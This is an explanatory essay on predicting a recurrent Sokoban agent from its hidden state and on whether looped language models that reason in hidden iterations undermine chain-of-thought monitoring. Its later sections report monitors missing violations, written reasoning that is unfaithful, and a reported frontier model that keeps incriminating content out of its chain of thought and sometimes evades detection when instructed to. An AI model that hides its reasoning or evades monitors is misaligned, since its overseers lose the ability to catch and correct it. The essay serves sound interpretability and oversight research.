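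### Five actions against fifty steps

The DRC's hidden state helped only moderately in predicting the next five actions, yet the box-direction probe predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. These results are compatible, mainly because the two methods predict different things. The probe predicts, for example, that a box will at some point leave a certain square to the right, while the action predictor has to get the timing, the order of the boxes and the agent's path right for the next five steps. Even a predictor with 97% accuracy per action would get 50 actions in a row right about 22% of the time, if its errors were independent.

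Bush and colleagues found the same contrast within one network. Their probes decoded its routes far better than its next ten actions because, they explain, it is usually unclear which of the planned paths the agent will follow. The DRC's hidden state seems to contain much more information about where things will move than about when.

The probes also had an easier learning task. Each transition gives a probe 100 labelled squares but gives the action predictor only one sequence of five actions. 50,000 transitions would therefore give a probe five million examples and the predictor 50,000.

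Chung and colleagues also trained their DRC for only 25 million steps, a tenth as long as Bush's team trained theirs and an eightieth as long as Taufeeque's team did. In the longest-trained network, most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. A DRC trained for 25 million may not have a fully developed plan to read, so the moderate improvement could understate how useful a mature network's hidden state would be.

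### A repeat with path channels

Researchers could make the experiment more precise by training one predictor on the path channels that Taufeeque and colleagues identified in 2025 and another on an equal number of other channels. If the predictor trained on path channels did much better, the stored plan would probably be the reason. If both did equally well, the hidden state might just be a convenient description of the board.

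For the blue square, an observer could directly check the agent-movement channels at that location. This would probably produce some false alarms, because short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps and the question covers only five. The repeat should also include levels where the order of the boxes matters, since a map of routes helps least there. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

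In later research, Simmons-Edler and colleagues used the hidden state of their foraging agents to predict where an agent would be 50 to 100 steps later. Their predictions were better than chance only if they had also trained the network to output its current position. Agents without that training also did worse in large arenas. Removing most of the network's weights during training made positions moderately easier to read, with little effect on performance. A designer can therefore make an agent easier to predict, sometimes without making it less capable.

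*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) presents ROTE, a method that needs no access to the agent's internals. It infers a computer program that would produce the behaviour seen so far, then runs the program to predict what comes next. In one test, human participants watched 20 steps of another person's behaviour and predicted the next five actions. ROTE predicted people's actions about as accurately as the participants did. Such a program could capture many of the DRC's habits, but to predict the fatal push in the level with boxes A, B and C, it would also need to track how long the network had been computing.

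### What to record and restore

In that level, the agent first moves after three ticks in the failed run and 21 in the successful one. A useful log therefore has to include the hidden state, or at least the number of ticks, along with the boards and moves. Storing the DRC's hidden state takes about 77 kilobytes per step at four bytes per number, or less than ten megabytes for a 120-step episode.

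An observer who wants to recalculate the hidden state from logged observations needs a log that includes every repeated observation. A logging program that drops identical frames to save space would delete the records of the thinking steps that explain the different move.

An observer who simulates the agent has to restore its hidden state as well as the board. Suppose the real agent has had its six thinking steps, and the observer copies the board into a simulator but starts the network with an empty hidden state. The copy makes the fatal push, while the real agent plays the sound move. If the saved state comes from the middle of an environment step, the simulator also needs the tick count to run the right number of remaining ticks.

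In the middle of a level, the copy could rebuild some of the missing plan as it plays. But it would be doing so during the five steps the forecast covers, so it may get those moves wrong even if it eventually finds the same solution.

### Testing with different amounts of time

Testing an agent without extra thinking steps can underestimate its ability. The DRC of Taufeeque and colleagues solves 83.5% of the medium levels in at least one of two tests, one without thinking steps and one with six. A tester who ran only the first test would miss about 8% of those solved levels.

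Giving an agent more time to think does not always reveal more of what it can do. The network needed 128 thinking steps to solve one large level but failed another when given 32 or more. Testers should therefore try several amounts of time and report each result separately. Reporting only the best result for each level would give the agent credit for lucky changes in its play.

The tested range should include the delays the agent will meet in use. If a slow motor holds up a robot while its network keeps processing the same camera image, the network gets unintended thinking steps. Its next action may differ from the one it took in a test without delays.

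An observer who can read the hidden state during a run still needs these tests. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), which studies language models that write out their reasoning, separates predicting the outcome of the current run from predicting how a model would behave if someone ran it again. For the DRC, a plan decoded from the hidden state helps predict the current run, but an observer who wants to know what the agent would do with six more thinking steps has to run it with those extra steps.

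### Unfinished plans and idle moves

A plan that an observer reads early may change before the agent acts on it. In Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, an alarm triggered by the early plan to block the corridor would be premature if the agent were still waiting. Chung and colleagues warn that such false alarms could lead people to shut down an agent unnecessarily.

It is safer to read the plan over several ticks and see whether it is still changing. Before a push that can't be undone, an observer could run a copy of the network for six more thinking steps. If the copy then outputs a different push, the agent may be about to act too soon. This check would miss many mistakes, since six thinking steps at the start of a medium level fix only 29% of failures. It would also raise some false alarms, because the extra steps sometimes make a good plan worse.

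Moves that seem pointless need a similar check. Suppose the agent walks in a small circle at the start of a solvable level. An observer who has saved the hidden state can repeat the test by Taufeeque and colleagues, which replaced the walk with waiting. If the agent then takes the same route it took after circling, the circle probably only gave it time to compute. A designer who blocked such circles as wasted moves would take that time away.

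Circling can also mean that the level can no longer be solved. An observer can check this with a conventional Sokoban solver before interpreting the agent's movements.

An observer should also be less confident than usual in forecasts made at the start of an early circle, because the agent's plan tends to be poor then.

### What full access leaves open

An observer who has the weights, the hidden state and the current observation can calculate the probability of every possible next action. If the agent draws its action at random from these probabilities, the observer still can't be certain which one it will take. If the most likely action has a 95% probability at every step, even the best possible forecast will get five actions in a row right only 77% of the time. Chung and colleagues avoided this limit by making their agents always take the most probable action.

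A forecast for an agent that acts partly at random should give probabilities. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) tests such forecasts on language models that reason in text. It uses linear probes on a model's activations after each sentence to predict how likely a certain behaviour is later. The probes did much better than always guessing the average, but their estimates did not match the true probabilities exactly.

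Full access to the agent also doesn't reveal what the world will do. In the test where the game ignored a quarter of the actions, an observer couldn't tell from the network which ones would be ignored. An observer also couldn't tell from the network whether a delay will give it more ticks or another agent will move a box.

Even in ordinary Sokoban, nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting which box the DRC will push first. An observer can find out by running an exact copy ahead of the agent, but the result holds only for that board and hidden state. Moving a wall by one square can change which plan the agent follows, so the observer would have to run the copy again.

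## Do language models that reason in hidden states pose the same problem?

An observer who sees only the DRC's boards and moves cannot see the computation that distinguishes a fatal push from a sound one. Language models usually give an observer more to look at when they solve hard problems, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. But some newer models also repeat part of their computation on hidden states without producing text.

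A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a standard transformer runs its layers once. To solve a problem that needs a longer chain of calculations, the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back in the next run. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to jotting down the working of a hard maths problem. In latent reasoning, the model instead passes hidden states on without turning them into words.

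### Running the same layers again

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a language model, Huginn, that works much like the DRC within an environment step. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and three parts: a prelude $P$ that encodes the text $x$, a core $R$ that runs $r$ times, and a coda $C$ that turns the result into probabilities $p$ for the next token.

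$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e,\, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The starting state $s_0$ is random noise. As in the recall design of Bansal and colleagues, the core receives the encoded text again at every iteration. The prelude has two layers, the core four and the coda two, so with $r$ iterations a token passes through $2 + 4r + 2$ layers. That is 20 layers for 4 iterations and 132 for 32, using the same parameters. For comparison, the DRC applies 63 layers before its first move when given six thinking steps.

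Geiping and colleagues drew the number of iterations at random during training, with an average of about 32. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the finished model solved none with one iteration and 34.8% with 32. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of more iterations, because the model rarely had to answer after a single iteration in training. For a fairer comparison, they trained a second model to run the core only once. After the same amount of training text, it solved 1.8% of the problems, and the looped model solved 9.0%. The looped model also did far more computation, so the result shows that extra computation helps, but not that repeating layers is better than adding new ones.

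Extra iterations help more with some prompts than others. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 iterations when the prompt contained only the question, but after about 32 when it also contained 25 to 50 worked examples. When the model could stop as soon as its prediction had almost stopped changing, it took an average of 3.5 more iterations for moral scenarios than for high-school maths, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of how hard a person would find the question.

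Unlike the DRC, Huginn doesn't carry its hidden state forward and normally starts from new noise at every token. Like any transformer, it can still use activations stored for earlier tokens.

### Feeding hidden states back as input

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, took a different route with a method called Coconut. A standard model uses its last hidden state to choose a token, then looks up the list of numbers that represents this token and takes that as its next input. Coconut leaves out the token and uses the hidden state $h_t$ itself as the next input:

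$$x_{t+1} = h_t$$

If a 12-layer model does this six times before it answers, it makes seven passes and applies 84 layers in sequence. Written reasoning can be just as deep, but each result has to be put into words before the next pass can build on it. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so each token conveys at most 16 bits, while its hidden state for each token contains 5,280 numbers.

Hao and colleagues report that one hidden state in Coconut can encode several possible next steps, so that the model explores them in parallel, whereas written reasoning commits to one. Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that need a lot of search. The DRC also keeps two routes active at once before one suppresses the other, though nobody has shown that the mechanisms are alike.

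*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) lists Coconut among methods whose context grows as they compute, whereas a looped model repeats its layers without lengthening the context. An observer could therefore count Coconut's hidden steps from the length of the sequence, but would need a separate record of how many times a looped model ran its core.

### Decoding the iterations

The simplest way to read a hidden state in a language model is the logit lens. It takes the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final state into scores for all tokens, and applies it to a state $h$ from the middle of the computation:

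$$\text{scores} = W_U\, h$$

The highest-scoring tokens are what the model would output if it stopped there. The method works only if the intermediate state is in the format that the output matrix was trained to decode. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, it also can't show whether the model uses the recovered tokens.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, applied the lens to Huginn at 16 iterations. They gave the model sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 and made it answer without written steps. It got only 19% right, so they selected 67 questions that it answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model computes in the order a person would write the steps, 6 should climb the ranking of likely tokens first, and 7 later.

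Instead, Lu and colleagues found that both digits climbed quickly in the first few iterations, and the answer generally ranked higher. They also mention that the two swapped ranks at around the sixth iteration in most examples, which might mean the model was revising its answer, but they did not investigate this. The test could also have missed a real sequence of steps. The core has four layers, so the model may work out both the 6 and the 7 within one iteration, and the curves contain only one reading per iteration.

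The lens's results depend heavily on the layer and the decoding method. From the last layer of the core, the lens produced unrelated words such as "unity" and "friendships", but when the researchers passed the same state through the model's coda first, they got digits. In the first layer of the core, the plain lens produced digits and the coda produced general words such as "answer". An observer with the wrong decoder could easily conclude that a state contains nothing relevant.

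In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using the model's own output layers to read states only at the end of each iteration. They compared eight looped models with 1.3 to 3.5 billion parameters and recorded when the most likely token stopped changing.

| Models | Answer tokens settled after the first iteration | Later iterations |
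|---|---|---|
| Ouro (four versions), Parcae, Rec-OLMo | 76–89% | 90% by the second or third on most tests |
| LoopUS | 33% | 96% by the second |
| Huginn | 33% | 90% by the eighth to eleventh of 16 |

In most of these models, then, the loop seldom changes which word comes out. This is mildly reassuring, because an observer could focus on the tokens where it does. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* tried this on one of the Ouro models and found that the output was the same after every loop for over 95% of tokens. Many of the remaining changes affected only the phrasing.

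Later iterations can still have an effect after the top token has settled. In the six models in the first row, 73% to 88% of the change in the output probabilities came after that point. The model can also use the hidden state at this position when it computes later tokens, so an iteration could affect the rest of the text without changing the current word.

The loops also did no more work per token on harder problems. The number of times the top token changed differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest of five difficulty levels of maths problems. With the DRC, levels that needed more thinking steps had longer solutions. Language models may write more text when a problem is harder, which would leave the work per token unchanged. Huginn was an exception on plain arithmetic, where its top token changed 1.3 times on average for one-digit numbers and 1.7 times for three-digit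 ones.

Running the loop for longer than in training sometimes made predictions worse, as with overthinking in iterated puzzle solvers. Olszowiec and colleagues ran the smaller base version of Ouro for six iterations, though it was trained with four, and its accuracy in predicting the next word of the prompt fell from 60.5% to 58.0%.

### Do interventions confirm the readings?

Suppose a lens shows a 6 partway through the calculation of 2 × 3 + 1. To test whether the model uses that 6, a researcher could replace the part of the state that encodes it with the encoding of a 5, and see whether the answer changes from 7 to 6. This would be similar to the edits that made the DRC push a box in another direction. Lu and colleagues did not run this kind of experiment, but they recommend it for future work.

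Olszowiec and colleagues did intervene, but with random noise, so their results don't show what the states mean. Ouro and LoopUS receive the text only once, at the start of the loop, and noise four times as large as the starting state reduced their answers to broken or unrelated text. Models that receive the text again at every iteration were largely unaffected by noise fifty times as large. This supports the case for the recall design, but the comparison is uneven because the noise damaged the encoded text in the first group and only replaced one random starting state with another in the second.

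Researchers have also begun to study cause and effect in the models that feed hidden states back. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines Coconut and a related method, CODI, on three base models with up to four billion parameters. CODI trains one model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its reasoning, the student reasons in hidden states, and the training aligns the student's hidden states with the teacher's at certain steps. Researchers can therefore compare a hidden step with a written one, which they can't do with Huginn. But because the training creates this match, it can't show that a model without such training would reason in steps a person would recognise.

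Other work from 2026 suggests that a loop need not correspond to a step of reasoning. Olszowiec and colleagues cite a study by Blayney and colleagues, who found that looped layers go through stages like those of an ordinary feed-forward model and repeat them at every iteration. They also cite Wang and Reid, whose more elaborate lens remained valid in Huginn for only about two iterations. According to a third study, by Luo and Yu, an iteration can agree with the model's final answer without being correct, so an observer cannot tell whether an answer is right by watching it settle.

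Geiping and colleagues plotted how Huginn's states move across iterations. Many settle at a point, while others circle or drift steadily in one direction. They suggest that the model could use the drift to count iterations, but they did not test this. Circling alone also doesn't show what the model is computing. The states of Knutson and colleagues' maze networks also circled, while the networks' output stayed the same.

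### What Sokoban offers that language does not

The DRC was readable largely because the game told researchers what to look for.

| | DRC in Sokoban | Looped language model |
|---|---|---|
| Things to look for | boxes, targets and four directions | no fixed list, except in tasks built with known intermediate results |
| Where to look | activations laid out like the board, one place per square | one state per token, with no fixed place for an idea |
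| How to check a reading | compare it with the agent's later moves | compare it with later text, which may never mention the hidden step |
| Size of the state | 19,200 numbers for the whole board | 5,280 numbers for every token in Huginn |

The third row matters most. Bush and colleagues could label every square after a level had ended, because they could see whether a planned push had happened. If a language model considers an option in its hidden states and rejects it, no later event provides the label. Researchers therefore have to use problems whose steps they already know, such as sums, and a probe that works on sums may not work when the model is deciding whether to delete a file.

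A looped language model's states are closer to words than the DRC's were to arrows, at least if its developers trained it to stop after varying numbers of iterations. Any iteration might then be the last, so the output layers have to be able to turn each one's result into text. Several commenters on the LessWrong post who had worked with Huginn think this could make looped models easier to interpret than ordinary ones of the same depth. One of them adds that an observer still gets one token per iteration, much less than a connected passage of reasoning.

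Two methods used on the DRC clearly transfer: changing the number of iterations and reading the output before the computation has finished. Linear probes also work on language models, and some can forecast later behaviour in models that reason in text. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) uses the logit lens and automatic paraphrasing to reconstruct much of the reasoning of a model that writes in encoded text. However, that model isn't looped, and its encoded text provides a transcript to translate. In the DRC, researchers identified path channels and the kernels that extend them, and used edits to confirm how they work. Nobody seems to have published anything comparable for a looped language model.

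### Why written reasoning matters for safety

If a model writes out its reasoning, people or other models can check the text for signs of bad intentions before or after it acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this is a rare opportunity for overseeing AI systems. They accept that these checks will miss some misbehaviour and recommend using them alongside other methods. They also warn that the ability to monitor reasoning this way may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

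The case for monitoring written reasoning is strongest where a model has to write in order to succeed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier findings that written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation once a task is hard enough, and says latent reasoning is one development that could change this. Each additional loop lets a model do more before it needs to write anything, so a task has to be harder before written reasoning becomes necessary.

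In Huginn, looping alone was a poor replacement for written steps. Without written steps, the model solved 3.1% of GSM8K problems with 4 iterations, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. Lu and colleagues compare this with 24.9% when it could write. They label that figure as a result with 64 iterations, but Geiping and colleagues give the same figure for 32, so the label may be wrong. The gap is about fivefold either way. The large gains that Geiping and colleagues measured on these problems came from looping and writing together.

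If models stopped writing out their reasoning, we might lose less than it seems, because the text was never a full record. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test from April 2025 in which researchers at Anthropic added hints to exam questions. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These low figures may overstate the problem, because Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations counted as faithful by other measures.

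A more troubling result comes from a UK AI Security Institute simulation in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. As Exame points out, the published account doesn't give the number of cases or explain why the monitor did worse with the reasoning, and in other experiments the reasoning helped monitors notice problems that the actions didn't reveal. A plausible explanation of a bad action may persuade a monitor as it would a person.

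These failures are a good reason not to rely on written reasoning alone, but a weak argument for giving it up, since researchers could find them only because they had text to compare with the behaviour. When a model reasons in hidden iterations, researchers need a validated decoder before they can make even that comparison.

### Is a frontier model already doing this?

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. According to Kahn (2026) in *Fortune*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers criticised the report as alarmist but did not deny the technique, and said that OpenAI had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Astra is the only deployed frontier model publicly linked to hidden-state recurrence, with partial confirmation from its developer. OpenAI has not disclosed how many layers the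 model repeats or how often. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treats the details as rumours and questions whether looping has much to do with hidden reasoning.

Smaller models are better documented. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs the same 22 layers twice, giving it the depth of a 44-layer model. At that scale, looping looks like a way to save parameters. An ordinary model with 44 different layers would do as much hidden computation between two tokens, and people don't usually consider that a new kind of danger.

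Pachocki uses the same reasoning to defend Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If he is right, Astra can do little more between tokens than a somewhat deeper ordinary model could.

There are two reasons for doubt. The first is that depth per token may not be the right measure. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues let Huginn reuse stored activations across iterations, so an early iteration for a new token can read the result of a late iteration for a previous one. Chains of hidden computation can then continue from token to token and grow with the length of the text, as they do in the DRC. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* raises this possibility for Astra and describes an informal test in which models had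 to track a variable through a series of additions without written reasoning. Astra handled series about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. The author concedes that this proves nothing about the architecture, because a better-trained model might get more out of the same number of layers.

The second is that a developer can add loops much more easily than layers. Huginn was trained with about 32 iterations on average and can run with 64. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report, relays that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique. It is unclear whether anyone will want many loops, since each one adds computation for every token.

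OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text, and its other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. The overview does not mention recurrence.

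Pachocki attributes the downward trend to causes other than changes in architecture. But Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra lists architectural decisions among the causes, along with growing capabilities, training methods and efforts to save computation. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless architecture had only a small effect. A direct test would use the same monitoring tasks to compare two models that differ only in the number of loops. OpenAI is probably the only organisation that could run this test on a model like Astra.

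In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond a common limit until monitoring improves, for instance through a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) explains that the limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and notes that no other developer had signed up. Extra iterations lower Huginn's perplexity, so such a limit would reflect what a model gains from its loops, but it would not measure how much of the model's reasoning happens inside them.
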